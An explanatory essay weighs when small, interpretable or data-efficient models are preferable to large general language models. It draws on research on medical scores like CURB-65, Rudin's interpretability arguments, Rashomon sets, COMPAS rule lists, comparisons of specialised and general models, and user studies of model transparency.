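# Whether to Prefer Small, Understandable, Data-Efficient AI Models When Larger General Models Would Also Do the Job

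## What is the choice, and what does it mean that the larger model would meet the goal?

Someone who wants to use artificial intelligence (AI) for a task can often choose between a small model built for that task and a large general one, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do that task and many others. Some researchers argue that the small model is preferable even when the large one would also succeed, because people can understand it and because it needs less money, energy and data. Whether they are right depends largely on what "small", "understand" and "succeed" mean.

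Hospitals have to decide which patients with pneumonia can safely go home. Doctors have a short scoring rule for this, CURB-65, which gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A total of 0 or 1 means low risk, 2 moderate risk, and 3 or more high risk. A nurse can work it out on paper, and anyone can see why a patient scored 3. A hospital could instead give the patient's notes to a large language model and ask it for the risk.

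*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared two ways of automating such scores on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, using CURB-65 and five other medical calculators. In the first, a smaller language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, only read the notes and marked each finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then worked out which scores were still possible and asked a simulated clinician only for facts that could change the risk category. In the second, a frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, handled the whole case. When the clinician answered every question correctly, Haiku with code put 99.4% of patients in the right category and Opus 99.6%. When the clinician sometimes answered wrongly or not at all, Haiku with code was right more often (87.0% to 83.5%). On messy notes, Opus was right more often (99.8% to 98.6%).

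The case for the code-based design is that each decision can be audited, the code never answers before the evidence settles the category, and the system can run on modest hardware. A nine-billion-parameter model on a laptop did the reading about as well as a perfect reader would have. Vera Zúñiga does not claim that the design is more accurate, and the absolute figures are probably optimistic because a language model from the same family as Haiku and Opus wrote the notes. The design also shows that the hospital has more than two options, since a short rule can make the decision while an opaque model does the reading, with the code rejecting any finding for which the model cannot quote the exact words of the note.

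The general preference for small models has several origins. One is research on interpretable machine learning, meaning models whose workings a person can follow. This research goes back at least to the early 1990s, and its best-known recent statement is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Another is concern over energy use, which grew with language models. In 2023 Scientific American's *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn’t Always Better* cited an estimate that a day of worldwide ChatGPT use took as much electricity as about 33,000 US households. The article presented nearly the whole case for small models to a general audience, including wider access, smaller datasets and easier understanding. The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake told the magazine, "I'd rather try to understand a million parameters than a billion parameters."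 A third origin is opposition among AI researchers to scale as a norm. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) objects to that norm, in contrast to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods which exploit more computation win in the long run.

### Four properties that "small" runs together

The size of a model usually means its number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. But a model with many parameters can still use relatively little computation or memory. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) has 24 billion parameters but uses only 2 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. PrismML reports in *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) that it cut a model of 27 billion parameters from about 54 gigabytes to 3.9 by storing each parameter in little more than one bit.

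Generality is the range of distinct tasks that a model does competently. European law has to distinguish general models from narrower ones because the EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a combination of two criteria as a sign of generality. Training must have taken more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. According to the guidelines, this sign can mislead, because a model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or models the weather falls outside the definition even if its training took ten times that much computation.

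Models can also be more or less general. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, point out that researchers can adapt a general model a little or a lot, and that the more they adapt it, the less of the original remains. So a specialised model may be built from scratch or adapted from a general one.

Data efficiency means reaching a given level of performance from few examples, so whether a model is data-efficient depends on which examples one counts. A language model that learned from trillions of words is extremely inefficient if all its training data count, but it may need nothing beyond an instruction if one counts only the data that the new task adds. People on both sides of the dispute appeal to data efficiency. Baxter and Germani, who write about medical imaging, name it as the main reason researchers state for using large pretrained models.

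Understandability is the hardest to define. Here, a model is understandable if a person can follow its workings well enough to check, correct or contest its outputs. Rudin says no single definition could serve every field, but suggests that for tables of meaningful data the shortness of a model is a useful guide, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. An opaque model, or "black box", is either too complicated to follow or kept secret by its owner. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, is opaque because it is secret. Judging from its documentation, people could probably understand it well enough if the company published it.

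These properties often travel together, as they do in CURB-65, but they need not:

- Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) presents a small general language model with 1.7 billion parameters, which fits in about one gigabyte. The company trained models of this family on 22 trillion tokens. It is cheap to run, but hardly data-efficient if all the training counts, and nobody can follow 1.7 billion parameters by reading them.
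- Evo 2 is a large specialised model. Brixi, Durrant, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, and it predicts, among other things, which mutations cause disease. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* acknowledges that it takes significant computing resources to run.
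- A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no conditions, can be tiny next to any language model and still too big to read. Rudin notes that common methods for growing trees may use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. A doctor could trace one patient's path through the larger tree, and that is worth something, but could not survey the tree and see what it does to patients in general.

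Evidence about one property is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, researchers can show that a small model saves electricity without learning whether anyone can understand the model.

### Three situations

A model meets the goal when it reaches the level of performance the task requires, which may be well below the highest level attainable. Assuming that the larger model would meet the goal leaves open how the smaller one would do. Both may meet it about equally well. The smaller one may fall short, or nobody may yet know whether it meets the goal. Or both may meet it, with the larger one exceeding it by a margin that somebody might care about.

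Vera Zúñiga's figures show how easily one of these situations turns into another. On messy notes, the code-based system scored 98.6% and the frontier model 99.8%. If a hospital requires 98%, both systems are adequate and the frontier model is better than necessary. If it requires 99%, only the frontier model is adequate, unless the hospital makes a small change to the code-based system. Having the code also ask the clinician to confirm doubtful values raised its score to 99.1%. On clean notes, the systems scored 99.4% and 99.6%, which most hospitals would consider equal. A hospital doesn't know which of these cases it is in until it runs a trial on its own wards.

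The hospital also has to say what the goal is. In that test, both systems computed a score that doctors had already chosen. If the goal is to predict who will die, the hospital also needs to know how well the score does that. Statisticians often measure this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. *Assessment of disease severity in hospitalized community-acquired pneumonia* reports an AUC of 0.73 for CURB-65. *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models* reports 0.78 for a system built around ChatGPT that predicted death within 28 days. These results don't show that the language model is better, because the patients differed and those in the ChatGPT study all had severe disease.

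The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* lists several specialised models that beat CURB-65 on the same patients. One of them, with an AUC of 0.83, did not beat SOFA, an older score that adds up points for failing organs. SOFA reached 0.95 in the study where CURB-65 scored 0.73. A more complex model may therefore look better only because the short rule it was compared with is weak.

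### Good enough, or best?

Does it matter that a model exceeds the goal? Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that a chooser maximises, which means ranking all the options and taking the best one. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) described a less demanding way to choose. The chooser sets an "aspiration level" that divides outcomes into satisfactory (1) and unsatisfactory (0), then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and takes it. Simon later named this satisficing.

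Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also replied that money beyond the acceptable price may add so little value that rating offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory is a fair approximation.

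The reply about successive offers helps little once the hospital has tested both systems, because both options are then available at once. It does help earlier, when each further trial takes time and money. The reply about diminishing value is more promising, but it has to be justified case by case. The gap between 99.4% and 99.6% is two patients in a thousand, and whether that is negligible depends on what happens to those two patients.

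Satisficing does not always favour the smaller model. Simon's procedure requires every possible outcome of the chosen option to be satisfactory, so if only the larger model is certain to meet the goal, a satisficer chooses it. If both are certain to meet it, the procedure allows either, and the choice must be made on other grounds. A maximiser can also choose the smaller model if money, energy and understanding count towards the total to be maximised. The two approaches differ mainly when the larger model exceeds the goal, because a maximiser weighs the extra performance and a satisficer about performance ignores it. Simon presented satisficing chiefly as something people often appear to do, so anyone who uses it to tell a hospital what it *ought* to do must defend that use separately.

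### Choosing a model and choosing a direction for research

The hospital discussed so far chooses among existing models to serve its patients. A laboratory, a funding body or a doctoral student instead chooses what kind of model to work on, which affects what hospitals will be able to choose from in ten years. For them, "the larger model would also do the job" is a forecast that further scaling would eventually reach the goal, whereas for the hospital it is a claim about a product that it can test.

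The reasons differ as well. Baxter and Germani mapped the values behind the choice in medical imaging. They found that the wish for novelty and the hope of extracting scientific knowledge from a model favour building one's own, while speed, ease of research and access for researchers in poorer countries favour reusing a large pretrained model. Hardly any of these values bear on whether a particular patient with pneumonia should go home. It could be reasonable both for a hospital to use a large general model this year and for a public funder to pay for work on small ones.

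### The argument and the strength of its conclusion

For the choice of a model, the argument has four premises:

1. The smaller model is good enough: it meets the goal.
2. It is easier to understand, and it needs less energy, money and data.
3. These are moral or practical reasons in its favour.
4. Nothing that the larger model adds outweighs them.

The conclusion is that one should prefer the smaller model. The research version replaces "is good enough" with "could become good enough".

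The claim that the smaller model is good enough can be tested once someone has defined "good enough". The premise about understanding and resources combines four claims, and some of them are true of a decision tree with 200 conditions while another is false. Even a single consideration can count both for and against the larger model. Baxter and Germani observe that environmental concerns favour the large pretrained model in training, because researchers reuse work already done, but count against it in use, because each answer takes more computation.

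The premise that these are reasons covers reasons of different kinds. Saving the hospital money is a practical reason, while giving a patient grounds to contest a decision looks like a moral one. Some of the reasons also stop applying when circumstances change. Baxter and Germani regard data efficiency as a means researchers need when data is scarce, rather than something they value for its own sake. If they are right, a hospital with plentiful data has little reason to care about it. The last premise is the most disputed. A larger model may add accuracy, handle unusual cases better, or offer the convenience of one system for many tasks, and a critic can accept the rest of the argument and still think these benefits matter more.

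"Prefer" is also ambiguous. In its weakest form, the preference is a tie-breaker, used to choose the smaller model only when the two perform equally well. Few people would object to that. Rudin has proposed a law of this kind, under which nobody could deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an understandable one performs as well. The law would bind companies without requiring them to give up accuracy, so a rule's legal force is separate from how much it requires.

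A stronger reading makes the smaller model the default and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the larger one. This matters when nobody yet knows how well the smaller model would do. The hospital would have to try a short rule and record where it failed before buying a larger model. Rudin makes a milder proposal, that organisations introducing opaque models must report how accurate understandable methods are. Those reports would provide the evidence that such a default requires.

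Stronger again is a willingness to accept worse results. Rudin gives a formula that states the price. Among the possible models *f*, choose the one with the lowest value of

error(*f*) + λ × size(*f*)

where error is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, size is the number of rules it contains, and λ (lambda) is the amount of error one would accept to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, a list of eight rules has to beat a list of three by more than five percentage points to be worth its extra length. The formula leaves open what λ should be. For a hospital, that means deciding how many misclassified patients a simpler rule is worth.

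The strictest position requires using the smaller or more understandable model, whatever is lost by doing so. If no such model meets the goal, people do the task or it is left undone. The four premises cannot support this requirement on their own, because they assume that the smaller model is good enough and that the larger one offers no weightier benefit, and the requirement is meant to hold even when both assumptions are false. Its defenders need a further premise, such as that people have a right to decisions they can contest and that no gain in accuracy justifies violating that right.

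## How often can a smaller or simpler model do the job as well?

The answer depends heavily on the kind of data. Most of the evidence for small models comes from tables in which each row is a person or an object and each column is a meaningful fact, such as age or number of past arrests. There is less evidence for images and text, and hardly any for open-ended work such as writing software.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general law, although many engineers assume that a model loses accuracy as it becomes easier to understand. She makes this claim most firmly about tables with meaningful columns, where she argues that neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than short rule lists or logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. She also criticizes a well-known diagram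 of the trade-off, from a call for proposals by the US defence research agency DARPA, which was not drawn from data and had no units on its axes.

Rudin came to this view while working on New York City's power grid. Her team wanted to predict failures from free-text repair tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. They made larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data, abandoning false assumptions about how it was generated and training again. The most accurate final models were sparse, meaning they used few inputs. Understanding the model therefore improved the predictions in this case, but Rudin doesn't say by how much, and an opaque model trained on the corrected data would presumably have improved too.

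In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build an opaque model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an understandable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that opaque and understandable models performed equally well on FICO's data.

### COMPAS and the three rules

COMPAS, the secret rearrest score, takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced a rival to it from records in Broward County, Florida:

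1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, the list and COMPAS are similarly accurate in Broward County, with similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

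A long form also gives clerks more chances to mistype something. If they get 1% of entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73

or 73%. For a form with three entries it is about 3%. The comparison flatters the short list somewhat, because one wrong answer among 130 will often barely move the score, while a wrong age can reverse the prediction of the three rules. Still, Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes decided whether a person got bail.

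COMPAS is weaker evidence against complex models than its fame suggests. Experts designed it by hand, without machine learning, so a good opaque model might beat both COMPAS and the three rules. Rudin addresses this possibility by citing other comparisons, in which standard machine-learning methods and understandable ones predicted rearrest about equally well, however the researchers defined it. But two equally accurate tools can both be too inaccurate to help decide who goes to jail.

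### Counting across many tables

One study compared models on 90 tables of data. On its main measure, the best opaque model beat the best small one (with at most about seven rules, branches or weights) on 69% of the tables. The gap was slight on most tables, though each type was far ahead on a few. These results support a more modest claim than the one in an INSEAD Knowledge article based on the study. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that companies could use an understandable model without losing accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets.

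Someone who wants the best available model would therefore choose the opaque one more often than not. The small model would often be enough for someone who only needs a fixed level of performance, but they would have to check that it doesn't do much worse than the opaque one on their own data table.

The answer also depends on how performance is measured. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained three kinds of opaque model and four kinds of understandable model on two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that schools could tutor them. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know which ones to check. On both tasks, the best opaque model classified 89% of cases correctly and the best understandable model 88%.

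But the researchers assumed that schools could tutor only a quarter of the pupils and assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. The relevant measure is therefore the share of cases at the top of the model's list that belong there. For pupils, the best models of both kinds scored 77% on this measure. For houses, the opaque model scored 85% and the best understandable one 78%, a difference of 70 correctly targeted visits per thousand. The county might find 78% adequate, but someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the difference. The choice among understandable models mattered even more. For pupils, logistic regression scored 77% and a decision tree 58%.

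### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin's explanation for the small gaps is the "Rashomon set". The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as

{ *f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ error(*f\**) + θ }

where *F* contains all the models under consideration, *f\** is the one with the lowest error on the training data, and θ (theta) is the loss of accuracy one is willing to ignore. If the best decision tree misclassifies 30% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of *F* that belongs to the set.

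Rudin then argues that accurate simple models should often exist, even if they are hard to find. Her reasoning is that many different models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple model, or one that a simple model can closely imitate.

Rudin's conclusion does not follow from the number of models alone. Changing one parameter of a neural network very slightly produces another network that is about as accurate and just as unreadable, so a Rashomon set could contain endless variants of one network and no simple model. This is why Rudin wants the models in the set to make varied predictions. In the 2019 paper, Semenova and colleagues can prove that a simple model exists, but only if they also assume that the simpler class of models can closely approximate the larger one.

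To check whether a search is worthwhile without much computation, they suggest running several standard algorithms on the data. If the algorithms all perform about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set may well be large.

The same paper contains evidence that performance levels off as models grow. The researchers made decision trees deeper, or polynomials more complicated, one step at a time on 52 datasets. On every dataset, the best model's error in fitting the data fell at first and then stayed roughly constant, while the share of good models shrank. All these models were tiny by the standards of modern AI, so we can infer little from them about whether performance levels off between a million and a trillion parameters.

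### Noise

Why would Rashomon sets be large in medicine or criminal justice? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, blame noise, meaning the part of an outcome that the available facts cannot settle. Whether a released prisoner is rearrested may depend on whether they find a job next month, which no form can record. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. It will now be wrong in 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26% of cases. An error that occurs with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
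2. Greater variance widens the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new cases. One term in the researchers' bound on this gap grows with √(σ²/*n*), where σ² is the variance and *n* the number of training cases.
3. An analyst who tests the model on held-out cases notices the gap and switches to simpler models, such as shallower trees.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share comes close to the best of them, so the analyst has a good chance of finding one that is simpler still.

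The researchers proved the first two steps under stated assumptions. They observed the third on four real datasets, where standard testing selected shallower trees as they added noise. They supported the fourth with results on 19 datasets and a proof for decision trees.

The third step, the test on held-out cases, matters most because it shows whether simple models can match complex ones. The fourth step only compares simple models with the best *simple* model, and the analyst has no reason to go on to it if the complex model does better in the third. The complex model is likely to do better when there is little noise and the pattern is intricate. For example, people nearly always agree on whether a photograph shows a dog, but nobody has found a short rule for telling this from the pixels. Noise also limits how good any model can be, so a simple model may match an opaque one partly because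 both are often wrong.

### Objections, and the cost of looking

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, do not directly dispute Rudin's advice but think she argues for it badly. In their view, she gives no independent reason to believe that Rashomon sets are large in every field, or that the large ones contain understandable models. The work on noise, which appeared a few months later, partly answers their objection for noisy tabular data but leaves the question open for other kinds of data.

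They also object that a model may exist without anyone being able to find it. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Sometimes this doesn't matter much. CORELS took less than a minute to find the best rule list for Broward County and prove it was the best.

A deeper disagreement is about "hidden patterns", complicated combinations of inputs that help prediction but that nobody can easily describe. Rudin thinks that if a pattern is important enough for an opaque model to use, an understandable model might be able to use it too. Crook and colleagues reply that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for recognising images and processing language, with poor results, until neural networks that learned their own features did better. People recognise faces and understand sentences without effort, yet cannot explain how they do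 it in terms of pixels or word fragments.

Rudin gives a counterexample from image recognition itself. Some of her colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the bird's head with a typical sparrow's head. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network they derived it from. A person can see which parts the network compared, but the network learned how to measure their similarity, so it is understandable in a much weaker sense than three rules about age and past offences.

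Rudin accepts that understandable models can take considerable effort, computing time and expertise to build, and that many organisations employ nobody trained to do so. One of her collaborators spent months trying to construct a medical scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the numbers, before an algorithm helped him. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high, because the harm from a flawed model outweighs the analyst's extra time.

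Crook and colleagues agree about high stakes, but they argue that for a fair comparison, if one team gets months to refine a simple model, another should get months to improve an opaque model and work out explanations for it. They therefore add time to the trade-off between performance and understanding. On some tasks, a team with a fixed amount of time can improve performance only by giving up some understanding, but with more time it may improve both. This seems closer to the evidence than either the original trade-off or the claim that there is none, and it fits the power-grid project, where the gains came from repeated rounds of work.

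*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 understandable methods on 216 real tables of data and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually the best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, and a dataset's properties did not predict which one would be. An organisation disappointed by one decision tree therefore can't conclude that no understandable model would do the job. The benchmark included no opaque models, so it does not measure the trade-off between them and understandable ones.

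Not all researchers who build understandable models agree with Rudin. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) write that people today often have to choose between understandable models of limited performance and opaque ones. They aim to make that choice unnecessary.

### Specialised models against language models

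All these comparisons were between models built for the task. But the alternative to a small model is now often a general language model that wasn't trained for the task. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers to find out whether such models can replace specialised ones on nine kinds of data, including tables, networks, time series and molecules.

Language models compete well in a few situations. On tables with only a handful of labelled examples, what they have learned from text makes up for the missing data. As labels accumulate, gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, overtake language models at much lower cost. Language models also do well on mazes and maps already written out in symbols, and on databases of facts whose entries come with text descriptions. The database comparison was unfair, since the specialised models did not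 get the descriptions.

Some reported advantages of language models over specialised methods looked weaker when other researchers examined them. Tabula-8B's developers reported that their language model, which was adapted to tables, beat strong specialised methods by 5 to 15 percentage points. Other researchers then trained the same underlying model to follow instructions, without showing it any tables, and it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy on classification. They also found that some of the test data had been in Tabula-8B's training data.

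When language models answer questions about networks, such as who is friends with whom, their accuracy can depend on how the network is written out as text, which should not matter. In one experiment that Rezaee describes, researchers changed only this format, and accuracy changed by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. The order in which the members are listed can also affect a language model's answer, whereas the design of specialised neural networks guarantees the same answer in any order.

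Tan and colleagues took three widely used forecasting systems built around a language model and removed or replaced the language model. Across 13 datasets, the simpler versions beat the originals in most comparisons, with orders of magnitude fewer parameters and up to a thousand times less time for training and inference. Replacing the language model's learned parameters with random ones did not make the forecasts worse. Shuffling the past values barely changed the forecasts, even though the order of values is essential to a time series.

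So in these three systems the language model was expensive and contributed nothing useful. In each, however, engineers had attached the language model to numerical data it was never meant to read. Rezaee considers the result decisive for the three systems and leaves open whether it extends to others. The result does not show how well a current general model would forecast a company's sales if simply asked to, perhaps with the ability to write and run its own code.

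Rezaee finds no evidence that language models can generally replace specialised ones, but he sets a stricter test than a buyer might. The test is whether language models really compute with the structure of the data, while a buyer may only want correct predictions. On predictive performance alone, the review finds that language models sometimes match specialised ones, and only when examples are few. The review itself warrants caution because a single author screened the papers, and a check against an independent rater showed only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Also, only four of the 12 comparisons it relies on most reported or controlled how much computation each side used.

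A specialised model that wins such a comparison is not necessarily understandable. Many of the winners in Rezaee's review are neural networks or very large collections of trees, so these results support choosing a specialised model much more than they support choosing an understandable one.

The review also describes systems in which a language model builds or selects specialised models instead of doing the task itself. One of these systems earned medals in 64% of the machine-learning competitions its developers tested it on. At one company, a similar system cut the time for preparing a model's inputs from three weeks to a day. If tools like these can also search for understandable models, the objection about labour is much weaker. A hospital could then use a large model once to build a small one for daily use.

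### Sorting texts

General language models should compete best with specialised ones on text. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) tested how many labelled examples a small model needs to match a general one. Their smallest models were BERT and RoBERTa, with a little over 100 million parameters each. They trained these further on eight classification tasks and compared them with general models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, which received either instructions alone or instructions with a few examples.

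On average, small specialised models needed about 100 labelled examples to match general models, but the number varied widely by task. To beat a general model that had only instructions, they needed 30 or 40 examples for sorting news, questions or requests by topic, about 350 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a film review favourable, and 4,250 for answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. When the general model's instructions also included examples, the small models needed between 50 and 9,000 labelled examples.

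These figures are based on average performance over many training runs, and a small model trained on few examples can do well or badly by luck. It typically needed two to three times as many examples to be reliably ahead. On three of the eight tasks, no amount of labelled data put it reliably ahead of a general model that had seen examples.

Pecher and colleagues also found that larger general models were not consistently better than smaller ones, which is further evidence that size stops helping on some narrow tasks. Adapting language models of up to seven billion parameters to the task worked particularly well. With as few as ten labelled examples, these models came close to the results they achieved with all the data.

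The general models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much stronger. A small model therefore probably needs more examples to match them, and on the harder tasks it may no longer be able to. Results on the easier tasks have less room to change, because when a small model already sorts nearly all news stories correctly, a stronger model can be only slightly more accurate.

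### Open-ended work

Writing a program, drafting a contract or replying to whatever a patient asks has no fixed list of possible answers, as a sorting task does, so no scoring system or short rule list can do it. The only small alternative to a large language model is a smaller language model, and its parameters are no easier to read. Crook and colleagues suggest this is because, to predict the next word well, a model has to learn a vast number of subtle dependencies that are hard to describe simply, and larger models learned enough of them to write coherent text.

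Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, favour small language models for narrow, repeated yes-or-no judgements but accept that large ones are still better at open-ended writing and multi-step reasoning. This suggests dividing a large job into narrow questions that a small model can answer. They tried this on a job that normally takes experts a long time, recording which rare diseases of coordination have which symptoms. A logical procedure proposed general rules, for example that every disease with a certain three symptoms also causes slurred speech. A small language model then read relevant texts and either accepted each rule or named a disease that contradicted it.

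The procedure recorded every decision, so a person could inspect how each entry came about, but the entries were often wrong or missing. Starting from ten symptoms, the three small models that Yang and Lee tested scored between 0.29 and 0.52 on F1, which combines the share of a model's claims that are true with the share of the truths it finds. A perfect score is 1. These scores do not measure how much a larger model would have added. Even when the researchers fixed the diseases and symptoms in advance and left only the yes-or-no questions, the models had difficulty picking out the true pairs, so dividing up the job was not the only problem.

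## Are smaller models in fact easier to understand?

Very small models are usually easier to understand, provided the reader knows what their inputs mean. But shrinking a language model from a trillion parameters to a billion does not make it understandable. And in several experiments, people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at correcting its mistakes than people who could not.

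The answer depends largely on what someone wants to know about the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three kinds of transparency that researchers still use. Billa and colleagues, for example, used them to classify understandable models.

Simulatability means that a person could take a model's inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. A nurse can do this with CURB-65. Simulatability depends mostly on a model's size, and Lipton points out that a long rule list or a linear model with many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He admits that "reasonable" is vague, but human capacity is limited enough that the vagueness spans only a few orders of magnitude. At one parameter a second, a person would need 12 days just to read a million parameters and 32 years to read a billion.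 In practice, nobody could work through either model by hand, so shrinking a model makes it simulatable only if the result is very small.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. For example, one condition in a decision tree might pick out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A small model can fail this test if its inputs are obscure. According to Lipton, linear models often match neural networks only when engineers give them heavily processed inputs, and the weights then apply to quantities that are hard to interpret. Even the weight of a familiar input can mislead. A model may link flu vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

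Algorithmic transparency concerns how the model was trained. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution. They have no such proof for modern neural networks, and making a network smaller does not change that.

A hospital may care most about a fourth kind of understanding, which is knowing when a model will fail. Lipton describes a model of pneumonia deaths that predicted a *lower* risk for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat aggressively, patients with asthma would lose the care that had protected them. A doctor could spot this problem in a short list of rules, but only by knowing how hospitals treat patients with asthma, which the model doesn't show. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) makes the same point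 about changes in the patient population, which even someone who knows exactly how a model works can miss.

### What people do with a model they can see

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether seeing a simple model's workings helps people use it. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online and recorded their hypotheses in advance.

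Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Some had a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight. The researchers adjusted the two models to make the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from what people saw.

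In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then went through 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, it predicted $1.5 million, which was clearly too high.

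People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing their model's predictions. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model were worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Eight weights seem to have been too many for people new to the task. The average error differed by up to $129,000 between groups.

Being able to predict the model did not make people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-fact model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions. Everyone would have done better by accepting the model's predictions. The groups' own price estimates differed in accuracy by only about 1% of the average price.

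People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's mistaken price for the apartment with three bathrooms. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model guessed $1.48 million on average. The second experiment, which used prices typical of the whole country, gave the same result, but the third did not. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, so they may have looked more carefully at each apartment.

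The researchers suspected that the visible weights distracted people from the odd layout. People who could predict the model's price may also have taken that price as their starting point. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and showed some participants a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less. The warning led both groups to correct the model more, and the difference between them disappeared.

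These participants were laypeople who had used the model for a few minutes, so a doctor who has used a scoring rule for years might do better. The experiments also measured whether people corrected a price, which they could do without knowing why the model was wrong. The results therefore give little reason to think that visible workings are useless to an engineer looking for a flaw. They do suggest that even a hospital with a simple model should add an automatic warning about unusual patients.

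Bell and colleagues, who compared the accuracy of models for schools and tax assessors, also tested how well people understood them. Participants predicted a model's output for a given pupil or house and named the input that had mattered most. Their scores did not differ significantly between understandable and opaque models, and the highest scores on both tasks came from people using opaque ones. People shown a decision tree often named the condition at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

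Bell and colleagues define understanding as knowing what a model does, as opposed to how it works. That may be enough for a school administrator, but a parent who wants to show that the model mishandled their child's record probably needs to know how it works.

Later experiments are mixed:

- *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether explanations helped people tell which of two models was more accurate. The simplest kind of explanation worked best, but the number of inputs it listed made no detectable difference.
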